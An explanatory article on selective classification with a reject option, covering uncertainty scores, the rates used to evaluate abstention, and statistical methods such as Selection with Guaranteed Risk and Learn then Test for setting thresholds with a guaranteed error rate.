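# Selective prediction with a guaranteed error rate, and recall at fixed precision as a safety trigger

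## What does it mean for a classifier to abstain?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit for a scanned character, or "benign" or "malignant" for an image of a tumour. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when it does little better than guess. In selective prediction, also called classification with a reject option, the system can abstain, which means it withholds its prediction and outputs a signal instead. Its designers decide what the signal triggers, such as a "don't know" response, a referral to a human reader, or a car handing control back to its driver. Abstaining lowers the error rate on the remaining predictions but leaves some inputs without an automatic answer.

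The idea dates from the early days of machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the recognition of worn or noisy print as a problem in statistical decision theory, in which every outcome, including rejection, has a cost and the best system has the lowest expected cost. He also considered a version without costs, which minimizes the error rate at a given rejection rate. VisionBib's *General Character Recognition Issues*, an annotated bibliography, lists the paper as the first to introduce rejection into classification. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. Garris and Wilson, in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*,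 tested a simple threshold on the strongest output of a neural network that read handprinted text. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to deep networks and added a guarantee on the error rate.

### The threshold rule

Besides the classifier, the rule needs an uncertainty score and a threshold. The uncertainty score is a number u(x) that goes with the prediction on input x and is low where the prediction deserves trust. With τ as the threshold, the rule reads:

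- accept the prediction if u(x) ≤ τ;
- trigger if u(x) > τ.

Accepting a prediction means using it. Triggering means firing the signal, after which someone withholds or reviews the prediction. In many papers, the rule uses a confidence score, which is high when the prediction deserves trust, and accepts predictions that score above the threshold. Negating the score and the threshold turns this into a rule that triggers on high scores.

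The score that takes the least computation is available from almost any neural classifier. The network's last layer, the softmax, turns the raw outputs (one per class) into positive numbers that sum to one. The largest belongs to the predicted class, and one minus that number can serve as u(x). Another common score takes more computation and relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. If dropout stays on after training, repeated passes over the same input give slightly different outputs, and the variance of the output for the most probable class indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

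A confidence score that takes more computation is not always better. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared the softmax score with dropout, which takes more computation, on image classifiers. The two gave nearly identical results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the softmax score was clearly better. When the classifier accepted 60% of the images, its error rate on those images was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with dropout.

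A score can also miss inputs that are unlike the training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies where the model cannot recover the right label in some region of the input space, because the classes overlap there or the model is too simple for the true pattern. Novelty rejection applies when an input is unlike anything in the training data, as can happen when a sensor breaks. A classifier that has learned only to tell the classes apart has no information about how unusual an input is, so its outputs support ambiguity rejection but give little help with novelty rejection. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) reports that the softmax score tends to be overconfident on both unrecognisable and ambiguous inputs.

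### Ranking and calibration

The threshold rule only compares u(x) with τ, so applying the same order-preserving transformation to both, such as squaring positive values, doesn't change which predictions it accepts. Softmax outputs are therefore usable even if they are poor probabilities, and Geifman and El-Yaniv require only that an ideal score provide a "coherent ranking". *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) makes the same point for language models, that performance under a threshold depends on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

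In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that the same kind of rule is optimal for three goals: minimizing total loss when abstention carries a penalty, accepting the most predictions under a cap on their error rate, and minimizing the error rate when the system must accept some minimum share of inputs. The rule accepts an input when its probability of error is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. Inputs exactly at the cut-off may need a weighted coin toss. Any score that ranks inputs in the same order as their error probabilities can be used instead of the probabilities themselves.

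A confidence score is calibrated if, among predictions with confidence 0.9, about 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level. A score can separate correct predictions from wrong ones without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a classifier reports 0.99 on every correct prediction and 0.98 on every wrong one. Its confidence on the errors is far too high, but a threshold between the two values separates right from wrong perfectly. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and reports 0.9 on every input is perfectly calibrated but useless for abstention, because any threshold accepts either all of its predictions or none.

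Recalibration therefore often doesn't change the rule. Rabanser shows that a correction which preserves the order of the scores cannot repair errors of ranking. Temperature scaling, a popular correction, divides the raw outputs by a single number T before the softmax. It never changes which class comes first on a given input, and with two classes it also keeps the order among inputs. With three or more classes it can change that order. Suppose that on input A the raw output of the predicted class leads its two rivals by 2 and by 20, and on input B it leads both by 3. The largest softmax outputs are 0.88 for A and 0.91 for B, so B ranks as the safer prediction. With T = 2 they become 0.73 and 0.69, so A ranks as safer. Whether such a swap helps or hurts is largely a matter of luck, since people tune T to match confidence to accuracy.

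The numerical value of the score does matter when the threshold comes from a calculation. Let an error have a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of c. Accepting a prediction that is correct with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so Chow's rule rejects whenever 1 − p is larger than c. With c = 0.1, it keeps only predictions with p of at least 0.9. If the model reports 0.9 when the true probability is 0.8, the rule keeps predictions it should have rejected. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated class probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Another option is to choose the threshold by counting errors on a calibration set, which is a set of labelled examples not used in training. Despite the set's name, this procedure need not make the score calibrated in the sense above.

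### Counting the outcomes

Every prediction is either correct or wrong, and the rule either accepts it or triggers. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, build their measures on the resulting four groups. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, and the rule accepts 800 predictions, 16 of them wrong. It then accepts 784 correct predictions and triggers on the other 200, of which 84 are wrong and 116 are correct.

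| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 784 | 16 | 800 |
| Triggered | 116 | 84 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the rule accepts, here 80%. The trigger rate is the share on which the signal fires, here 20%. For a classifier that either answers or abstains, the two add up to one. Selective error, which much of the literature calls selective risk, is the error rate among accepted predictions, here 16 of 800, or 2%. The classifier's overall error, with no rule in place, is 10%.

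Selective error means little without coverage, because a system can lower its error by accepting only a few very easy inputs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and an undefined selective error, since there are no accepted inputs to divide by. The 2% figure also comes from only one sample. A guarantee on selective error is a statistical statement of how far that sample supports a promise about future predictions.

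The remaining rates come from the general theory of detection, where a rule tries to select the "positive" cases from a population. Precision is the share of selected cases that are positive. Recall is the share of positive cases that the rule selects. The base rate is the share of positive cases in the whole population, which is also the precision that random selection would achieve on average.

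### Two meanings of "positive"

Those definitions don't specify what counts as positive, and the literature on abstention uses two opposite conventions, often without comment. In the acceptance view, a correct prediction counts as positive, and selecting a prediction means accepting it. In the alarm view, the positive case is an error (or a harmful case, for alarms on events in the world), and selecting means triggering the alarm. The same 1,000 predictions therefore produce two sets of figures, one under each convention.

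| | Acceptance view | Alarm view |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | correct prediction | wrong prediction |
| Base rate | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |
| Precision | 784 of 800 = 98% | 84 of 200 = 42% |
| Recall | 784 of 900 = 87% | 84 of 100 = 84% |
| A false positive is | an accepted error (16 cases) | a needless trigger (116 cases) |

In the acceptance view, precision is one minus selective error. A paper could report this same rule as having 98% precision or 42% precision, depending on whether it measures acceptances or triggers. Comparing each figure with its base rate makes the gap less misleading. Random acceptance would already have 90% precision, 8 points lower, while random triggers would have only 10%, so 42% is more than four times the chance rate.

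"False positive" is the more misleading phrase because its meaning depends on which cases count as positive. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) uses FPR95, the probability that a wrong prediction is accepted as correct when the threshold accepts 95% of the correct ones. A low FPR95 therefore means that few wrong predictions are accepted. To a hospital engineer, a low false positive rate would mean few false alarms, which belong to a different cell of the confusion matrix. Recall at fixed precision, the largest share of positive cases that a rule can select while keeping precision at or above a set level, also changes meaning with the choice of positive class.

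Some papers report both views and distinguish them with a suffix. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* reports the area under the precision-recall curve as AUPR-S when successes are the positives and AUPR-E when errors are. *STEP* (2026), which studies whether language models' answers are correct, uses AUPR-C and AUPR-E. Its models answer between 60% and 90% of benchmark questions correctly, so errors are the minority, and *STEP* considers AUPR-E more informative for catching them. That seems right for a safety trigger. The acceptance view is more natural for a user who wants to know how much work the system can take over.

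In both views, the positives depend on which predictions the classifier gets wrong. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that each model therefore creates its own detection problem, so these measures cannot directly compare models. If retraining cuts the errors in the example from 100 to 50, the base rate in the alarm view falls from 10% to 5%. Alarm precision may then drop even though the classifier has improved.

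### How the rates constrain one another

The two views are tied together by simple bookkeeping. Every error falls either among the accepted predictions or among the triggers. The accepted errors, as a share of all inputs, equal coverage times selective error. The triggered errors equal the trigger rate times the share of triggers that are errors. Hence:

**overall error = coverage × selective error + trigger rate × share of triggers that are errors**

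In the example, 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.42 = 0.016 + 0.084 = 0.10.

For a fixed classifier on a fixed population, the overall error on the left side is constant, so changing the threshold only shifts errors from one term to the other. The alarm precision can be calculated from the overall error, the coverage and the selective error, and here it is (0.10 − 0.016) / 0.20 = 0.42. A paper that reports only the acceptance view therefore usually gives enough information to calculate what fraction of its triggers were justified.

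The same accounting gives an upper bound on coverage. The accepted correct predictions cannot outnumber all the correct ones, so coverage × (1 − selective error) is at most 1 − overall error. With 10% overall error and 2% selective error, coverage is at most 0.90 / 0.98, or about 92%. Even a rule with a flawless ranking would therefore have to trigger on about 8% of inputs. The rule in the example triggers on 20%, and the extra 12 percentage points are due to its imperfect score.

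Whether the rule is worth using depends on how bad a trigger is compared with an accepted error. One of the measures that Condessa and colleagues propose, classification quality, counts a decision as right if the rule accepts a correct prediction or rejects a wrong one. The example scores 784 + 84 = 868 right decisions in 1,000, whereas accepting everything would score 900. The rule does harm on this measure because a needless trigger weighs as much as an accepted error. In most safety settings it should weigh far less. Suppose an accepted error carries a loss of 1 and any trigger a loss of ρ, a form of loss that the same paper considers. The total is 100 without the rule and 16 + 200ρ with it, so the rule lowers the total when ρ is below 0.42, which is the alarm precision. The identity shows that this holds in general, because the alarm precision is the average number of errors prevented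 per trigger, and each trigger adds a loss of ρ. But that average covers all 200 triggers, and the ones nearest the threshold are usually the least likely to be errors. A rule that lowers the total may therefore still trigger too often, and a looser threshold could lower the total further.

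## How is a threshold set so that the error rate is guaranteed?

A threshold can be designed to meet one of two goals. The first, from Chow, is to assign a loss to each abstention and minimize the total loss. The second, which Franc and colleagues credit to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, is to choose a target error rate and accept as many predictions as possible without exceeding it. Franc and colleagues point out that the loss for an abstention is hard to choose when errors and abstentions are measured in different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of assigning a loss to each time an autopilot hands a car back to its driver.

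### A price or a target

Both forms lead to the cut-off on the probability of error that Franc and colleagues proved optimal, but its value differs. When abstaining carries a fixed penalty, the cut-off equals that penalty (with the loss from an error set at 1). When the error rate has a target, the cut-off usually lies above the target, because the target limits the average probability of error, so very safe predictions can offset riskier ones.

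Suppose that 60% of inputs are easy, with an error probability of 0.5%, 20% are moderate, at 2.5%, and 20% are hard, at 30%. With a target of 1%, the best rule accepts all the easy and moderate inputs, since their average error rate is (0.6 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2.5%) / 0.8, which is exactly 1%. The error probability on each moderate input is then two and a half times the target. Accepting only inputs whose error probability is below a cutoff produces the same rule for any cutoff between 2.5% and 30%.

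The two forms give different results when the mix of inputs changes. If easy and moderate inputs each made up 40% of the population, a rule with a penalty of 0.1 for abstaining would still accept both, and the selective error would rise to 1.5%. Meeting a target of 1% would require rejecting two thirds of the moderate inputs. A fixed penalty therefore keeps the trade-off between errors and abstentions constant while the error rate varies, whereas a fixed target keeps the error rate constant while the trade-off varies. The target is more convenient for a safety case, which usually has to state an error rate.

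Franc and colleagues derived these optimal rules for a known distribution of inputs and labels. In practice, a designer has a score of uncertain quality and a limited calibration set, and can't be certain that any threshold meets the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore allow a small failure probability δ. Their method must use the calibration set to choose a threshold so that the true selective error exceeds the target with probability less than δ.

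### What a count of errors can certify

Loosening the threshold until the error rate among accepted calibration examples reaches the target is too optimistic, because that rate can fall below the true one by chance. If the true selective error at some threshold is 1%, then 1,000 accepted examples contain 10 errors on average, but 6 or 14 would not be unusual. A count of 10 could just as easily come from a threshold whose true error is a little above 1%.

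A statistical upper bound allows for this luck. Take a threshold that someone fixed before looking at the calibration data, and suppose it accepts m examples. Each of them is wrong with the same unknown probability, independently of the others, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. If k of them turn out to be wrong, the upper bound is the value b that solves

**∑ⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ**

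where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples out of m. The left side is the probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true error rate were b. It falls as b rises, and the bound is the point at which it has fallen to δ. The true error can lie above b only if the sample was unusually lucky, and the chance of that much luck is at most δ.

If none of the accepted predictions is wrong, the sum has a single term. For 1,000 accepted predictions and δ = 0.05, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives b = 0.3%. So with this δ, 1,000 examples without an error are not enough to guarantee an error rate of 0.1%.

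Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 accepted predictions are wrong. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of 10 or fewer errors would be about 58%, so the data don't rule out 1% or slightly higher rates. The probability is still about 12% at a true error rate of 1.5%, and it falls to 5% at just under 1.7%. The certified bound at δ = 0.05 is therefore 1.7%, although the observed rate is 1%. Certifying 1% with 1,000 accepted predictions requires at most 4 errors, because 5 give a bound of 1.05%.

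Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper. Geifman and El-Yaniv take it from a 1992 paper by Gascuel and Caraux and stress that no tighter numerical bound is possible in this setting. Simpler formulas give considerably looser bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for averages of bounded quantities, gives about 4.9% for the same 10 errors in 1,000. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) compared the Clopper–Pearson bound with two newer alternatives on scores that predict whether a language model's reasoning reaches the right answer. Neither alternative led to higher coverage for any of the 21 model-score pairs he tested.

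### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

The bound applies to one threshold, and the designer wants the loosest threshold that passes. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, looks for it by binary search:

1. Sort the n calibration examples by their scores.
2. Take the score of the middle example as the threshold, and count the examples it accepts and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper bound from these two counts, using δ divided by the number of steps in the search, which is log₂ n rounded up.
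4. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one, each time halving the range that remains.
5. After the last step, return the final threshold and its bound.

With 2,000 calibration examples the search takes 11 steps, so a δ of 0.05 becomes about 0.0045 per step. Suppose the target error rate is 2%, and the first threshold accepts the 1,000 most trusted examples, 10 of which are wrong. At the smaller δ, the upper bound on the error rate is about 2.1%, which misses the target, so the search tries a stricter threshold that accepts 500 examples. If only 1 of those is wrong, the bound is 1.5%, which meets the target, so the search loosens the threshold to accept 750. With 4 errors there, the bound is 1.7%, which also meets the target, and the search tries 875 next.

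Dividing δ among the bounds accounts for checking more than one threshold. If each of 11 bounds fails with probability at most δ/11, the probability that any of them fails is at most δ, however the failures overlap. In the example, the division raised the bound for 10 errors in 1,000 only from 1.7% to 2.1%.

A user still has to compare the returned bound with the target, because the bound at the final threshold may be above it, as Park warns in *Selective Prediction*, a set of lecture notes on the algorithm. Park also notes that selective error need not fall steadily as the threshold tightens. If 1 of the 10 most trusted predictions is wrong and the next 90 are all right, the error rate is 10% at the stricter threshold and 1% at the looser one. The bound can also rise at very strict thresholds because they accept few examples, which makes it wide. Binary search can therefore move towards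 stricter thresholds when only looser ones would pass. This reduces coverage but does not by itself make an accepted bound wrong. Park shows that the true error rate does not have this problem when the score is perfectly calibrated, because precision then never falls as the threshold tightens.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers in 2017, with δ = 0.001. For CIFAR-10, they split about 10,000 labelled images in half, set the threshold on one half and measured the results on the other. With a target error rate of 1%, the rule accepted 78.6% of the test images, and 0.92% of the accepted predictions were wrong. For ImageNet, each half had about 25,000 images. They also tested an easier version of this task, top-5, which counts a prediction as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. With a target of 2%, the rule accepted almost 60% of the test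 images for ResNet-50, with an error rate of 1.9%. When only the best guess counted, it accepted 26% at the same target. The test error was below the bound in every case they report.

The bounds printed beside these results, however, are smaller than those the paper's equation gives. In the CIFAR-10 run with the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,911 calibration images with an error rate of 0.79%, or about 31 errors. With 13 steps, each step gets a δ of about 0.00008, and the equation gives a bound of about 1.5%, not the printed 0.99%. The same calculation for the ImageNet result gives about 2.3%, not 2.0%. The test error rates are still valid because they come from separate images, but they are estimates without a guarantee. The CIFAR-10 counts do not support the claim that the error is below 1% with a probability of 99.9%. Guaranteeing that would have required a stricter threshold,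 which would have accepted fewer images.

The algorithm is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, where a confident wrong match can mislead a chemist.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The designer first fixes a grid of candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, the null hypothesis is that its selective error is above the target. The p-value, computed from the calibration data, is the probability of seeing as few errors as observed, or fewer, if the true error were exactly at the target. If the p-value is small enough, the designer rejects the null hypothesis and certifies the threshold.

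For a single threshold, this test is equivalent to checking whether the binomial bound is below the target. With 10 errors in 1,000 accepted predictions and a target of 2%, the p-value is about 0.01, so one test at δ = 0.05 certifies the threshold, as does the 1.7% bound. With a target of 1%, the p-value is 0.58 and the test does not certify it.

Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one passes by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds on the grid. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.05, each p-value has to be below 0.0025, and 10 errors in 1,000 are no longer few enough to certify a 2% error rate. After the correction, all the certified thresholds meet the target simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer can therefore pick any of them, even using the same calibration data, and will usually want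 the one with the highest coverage.

The Bonferroni correction is needlessly strict on a fine grid, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same examples and so their tests are nearly identical. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend fixed-sequence testing in such cases. The designer orders the thresholds in advance, typically from strictest to loosest, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

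The procedure can fail at the first threshold it tests. If the strictest threshold accepts only 20 examples and all are correct, the upper bound on the error rate at δ = 0.05 is still 14%. With a target of 5%, the procedure stops there without accepting any threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide δ among them. Balaji tried starting at the first threshold that passed on the calibration data. This raised mean coverage to 43%, from 21% under a Bonferroni correction, but he notes that it has no proof of validity because the starting point depends on the calibration data.

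The ImageNet experiment in *Learn then Test* used a target error rate of 15%, δ = 0.1 and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, excluding those that accepted fewer than 25 images. Angelopoulos and colleagues set the threshold on 5,000 images, measured the selective error on 45,000 others, and repeated this over 100 random splits. Across the paper's experiments, fixed-sequence testing had much more power than Bonferroni, so it could certify thresholds that Bonferroni could not. A 15% error rate is far too high for most safety uses, so the experiment is better evidence that the procedure runs on a large problem than that it yields a useful safety rule.

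### Thresholds taken from the calibration sample

Selection with Guaranteed Risk takes its thresholds from the scores of calibration examples rather than a fixed grid, and the errors at each step determine which threshold comes next. The binomial bound, however, holds for a threshold that does not depend on the data. In their proof sketch, Geifman and El-Yaniv apply the bound at each step as if the threshold were fixed, then add up the failure probabilities. Park acknowledges that the set of thresholds depends on the data, but in his proof sketch he still gives each one the failure probability of a fixed threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* also states the bound for a fixed threshold before using it in the search.

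A calibration example's score can safely serve as the threshold if the examples are counted carefully. Balaji proved a version in which the designer fixes the ranks in advance, such as the 100th, 200th and 300th most trusted examples, and divides δ among them. Given the score of the 100th example, the 99 examples above it are independent draws from the population that scores above that value. The number of errors among them is therefore binomial, and the bound applies. The count must exclude the 100th example, and the rule must accept only scores strictly above its score. Many implementations include the boundary example. According to Balaji, this requires assuming that predictions exactly at the threshold are at least as likely to be wrong as the average prediction above it. That is plausible for a reasonable score, and with hundreds of accepted examples, including one more hardly changes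 the bound.

The search path is harder to defend because it depends on where the errors fall. The first threshold is always at the middle example, but the second can be at either of two places, the third at any of four, and the eleventh at any of about 1,000. Dividing δ by 11 accounts only for the thresholds that the search visited, but a simple sum of failure probabilities has to include every threshold it could have visited. With 2,000 calibration examples, dividing δ by 2,000 would certainly be enough.

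The cost of each choice is easy to compute for the running example of 10 errors in 1,000 accepted predictions, with 2,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05 overall:

| What the correction covers | δ for each threshold | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, fixed in advance | 0.05 | 1.7% |
| The 11 steps of a binary search | 0.0045 | 2.1% |
| A fixed grid of 20 thresholds | 0.0025 | 2.2% |
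| Every possible rank | 0.000025 | 3.0% |

Despite the gap in the proof, the algorithm may still meet its guarantee in practice. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their accepted examples, so their bounds tend to fail together, and the true failure probability is probably well below the worst case. However, *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) reports that a cruder method did not reliably deliver the guarantee in numerical experiments, despite the same kind of overlap. That method computes an uncorrected bound at each of L thresholds and chooses the loosest threshold that passes. Its failure probability can grow from δ to L times δ in the worst case, which the paper calls pessimistic because neighbouring thresholds overlap.

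A fixed grid of 20 thresholds does almost as well as the binary search in this example, so there is little reason to accept the gap. The grid can still be tailored to the score, as long as it is chosen using separate data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93% accuracy. It compared five uncertainty scores, took 21 candidate thresholds for each from a separate set of 1,000 images, and tested them with three sizes of calibration set. Dividing a δ of 0.05 among the resulting 315 rules leaves about 0.00016 for each. Even with this correction, a rule based on the entropy of the softmax outputs (a measure of how evenly they spread over the classes) accepted 84.8% of the test images, using 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%.

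Its observed error was 2.05%, less than half the 5% target. The gap comes from the binomial bound. A rule that accepts 850 of 1,000 calibration images can pass a 5% target at that δ only if at most about 20 of those 850 are wrong, or 2.4%. The rest of the 5% allows for sampling error and for the 315 tests. Gogulapati therefore distinguishes the target, the upper bound and the observed test error. A low observed error is not evidence that the target was too lenient, and the test set is not used in the certificate.

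Another remedy is to split the calibration data, choose a threshold on one part and test it once on the other at the full δ. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), which checks answers to mathematical problems with the proof language Lean, describes both this method and a Bonferroni-corrected grid. Splitting avoids the correction but leaves fewer examples for the test. In the running example, half the data would contain about 5 errors among 500 accepted predictions, and the bound would be about 2.1%, almost the same as for a grid of 20. Splitting becomes more attractive as the number of candidate thresholds grows, because the designer can search the first part in any way. If someone sees the result on the second part and then chooses another threshold, the test is no longer a single test.

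A uniform bound is the most general answer. It holds at every possible threshold simultaneously, so it stays valid however anyone chose the threshold and however often they looked at the data. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, to bound the share of inputs that a data-dependent threshold selects. The inequality limits the distance between the observed and true shares of a population below any cut-off. With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.9 percentage points at every cut-off. That is precise enough for coverage, but it is larger than a 1% target for the share of inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed a more refined uniform bound for error rates but found that it still performed poorly in practice. In a simulation with 5,000 calibration points, 1,000 thresholds and a target of 20%,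 Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing both certified thresholds, while the uniform bound certified none. Angelopoulos and colleagues expected this, because a uniform bound solves a harder problem than choosing one threshold requires.

### What the guarantee says

Writing α for the target, all of these methods aim at the same statement:

**P(selective error at the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ**

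The guarantee involves two probabilities. The selective error is a probability over future inputs, and the outer probability is over calibration sets. Suppose 100 laboratories each collect a calibration set from the same population and set a threshold with δ = 0.05. On average, at most five of them will choose a threshold whose true selective error is above the target. No laboratory can tell from its own calibration set whether its threshold is one of these. Collecting more calibration data usually allows a looser threshold, because it brings the upper bound closer to the observed error. It doesn't change δ, which the user chooses.

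Another kind of guarantee controls the error on average over calibration sets instead of with high probability. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives one for selective classification.

The guarantee also applies to the long-run error rate, so the error rate in a particular batch of accepted predictions can exceed the guaranteed rate. If the true selective error is 0.9%, 12 errors in 1,000 accepted predictions would be quite ordinary and would not contradict a 1% guarantee.

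The error rate is an average over accepted inputs, so it can hide large differences among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues give what they call a "surgeon-general's warning" that their method does not balance errors across classes of object, groups of people or lighting conditions. Suppose the rule accepts 10,000 predictions and 100 are wrong. If all 100 errors fall in one group of 500 inputs, the error rate in that group is 20%, but the 1% guarantee still holds. The guarantee also doesn't limit the chance of error on any single input. An accepted prediction may have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, as the moderate inputs did in the example with a 1% target, or a much higher chance if the score ranks it badly.

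The bound remains valid even if the classifier is inaccurate or the score is poor. The proofs assume that the calibration examples and future inputs are independent draws from one population, and that everything else, including the model, the score and the grid, is fixed before anyone looks at the calibration labels. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge* describes its certificate as covering the complete frozen pipeline, including how the system normalizes answers. If the model, the score or the input population changes, the old threshold has no guarantee until someone tests it on suitable data. Neither δ nor the width of the bound accounts for these changes.

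A valid threshold may also be of little use, because the guarantee does not set a minimum coverage. With the same target of 2%, Geifman and El-Yaniv's rule accepted 85% of the test images on CIFAR-10 and 21% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. A procedure that always abstains never exceeds the target. Balaji shows that this also affects the meaning of δ, because δ limits the failure rate over all calibration sets, including those for which the procedure finds no threshold and abstains on everything. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the procedure finds a threshold for only 5% of calibration sets. Every threshold it finds could then give an error rate above the target, and the procedure would still be valid, since it would fail in only 5% of cases. Users see only the thresholds the procedure returns, so they need to know how often it returns one.

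## What happens when no threshold can meet the target?

A target for selective error can run into trouble at three points. While the system is in use, a single input can score above the threshold. Before that, calibration can fail to find any threshold that certifies the target. And when labels for past predictions come in, they can show that the deployed system has exceeded the target. Each event has its own rule and its own response (τ is the threshold and α the target, as before):

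| Signal | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | u(x) > τ for one input | Withhold or review that prediction |
| Failed certification | The upper bound on selective error is above α at every candidate threshold | Accept nothing automatically; get more labels or a better model |
| Breach alarm | A lower bound on selective error in use is above α | Stop accepting predictions; recalibrate or retrain |

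Triggers are routine, and each one concerns a single prediction. The rule in the earlier example triggers on 200 of every 1,000 inputs. A failed certification or a breach alarm concerns the whole system, so reviewing individual inputs doesn't resolve it.

### How many labelled examples a target needs

The binomial bound limits what a calibration set can certify, however good the classifier is. Suppose a threshold accepts n examples and all of them are correct. The equation for the bound reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, so the smallest error rate that n examples can certify is

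**b = 1 − δ^(1/n)**

Certifying a target α therefore takes at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) accepted examples with no errors. For a target of 1%, that is 299 examples at δ = 0.05 and 688 at δ = 0.001. Splitting a δ of 0.001 over the 13 steps of a binary search, as Geifman and El-Yaniv did on CIFAR-10, raises the minimum to 943.

This floor is close to ln(1/δ) / α, so a target ten times stricter needs ten times as many examples. Making δ ten times smaller adds only about 230 examples at a 1% target. The floor applies to accepted examples, so if the rule can accept only a fifth of all inputs, getting 943 accepted examples requires a calibration set of about 4,700.

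A designer who collects only the minimum number of accepted examples will usually fail, because a single error is enough to miss the target. For a 1% target at δ = 0.05, the minimum is 299. If the true selective error is 0.5%, 299 accepted examples will contain no errors only 22% of the time. With 1,000 accepted examples, the target allows up to 4 errors, and the chance of passing rises to 44%. With 2,000, it allows up to 12 errors, and the chance is 79%.

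### Too few labels or too poor a model

Certification can fail because the calibration set is too small or because the model is too poor for the target. These problems have different remedies, and a lower bound on the error rate helps to tell them apart. The bound uses the same binomial calculation with the opposite tail, and is the error rate at which k or more errors would have probability δ.

With a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.05, two thresholds fixed in advance can fail for different reasons. One accepts 200 examples with no errors. It fails because the upper bound on its error rate is 1.5%, but there is no evidence that its true error rate is above 1%, and it may well pass with more labels. The other accepts 1,000 examples with 30 errors. The lower bound on its error rate is about 2.2%, so its true error rate is almost certainly above the target, and more labels would only confirm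 this.

A model is too poor for the target when the lower bound on its error rate is above α at every threshold. Calibration data can rarely establish that for the strictest thresholds, because they accept so few examples. In a set of 5,000, a threshold that keeps the most trusted 1% accepts only 50. That is far below the floor, and too few to confirm that the threshold meets a 1% target even if it does.

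A model that can't meet the target when it classifies every input may still meet it by abstaining on some. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) gives an example with one measurement per case. The measurement is normally distributed, with mean 0 for low-risk cases, mean 2 for high-risk cases, and standard deviation 1 for both. The classes overlap so much that even the best possible classifier is wrong on 15.9% of cases if it has to classify every case. It can meet a 5% target by abstaining when the measurement is near 1, where the two classes are about equally likely.

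Stricter targets quickly become expensive in this example. If the two classes are equally common, the normal distribution gives the share of cases that the best rule can accept, and the floor at δ = 0.05 then gives the smallest usable calibration set:

| Target | Accepted examples needed | Share the best rule accepts | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 57% | about 105 |
| 1% | 299 | 19% | about 1,600 |
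| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1.5% | about 200,000 |

A poor model therefore also makes the calibration set too small, because fewer of the labelled examples count. The last column optimistically assumes no errors among the accepted examples. At these thresholds the true error equals the target, so a sample with no errors would occur only about 5% of the time.

Ndaoud and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for two normal classes. As the target approaches zero, a classifier can meet it by abstaining on a negligible share of inputs, provided that the classes are more than half as far apart as they would need to be without abstention. This result holds in the limit and is of little use for a 5% target, for which the best rule in the example abstains on 43% of cases.

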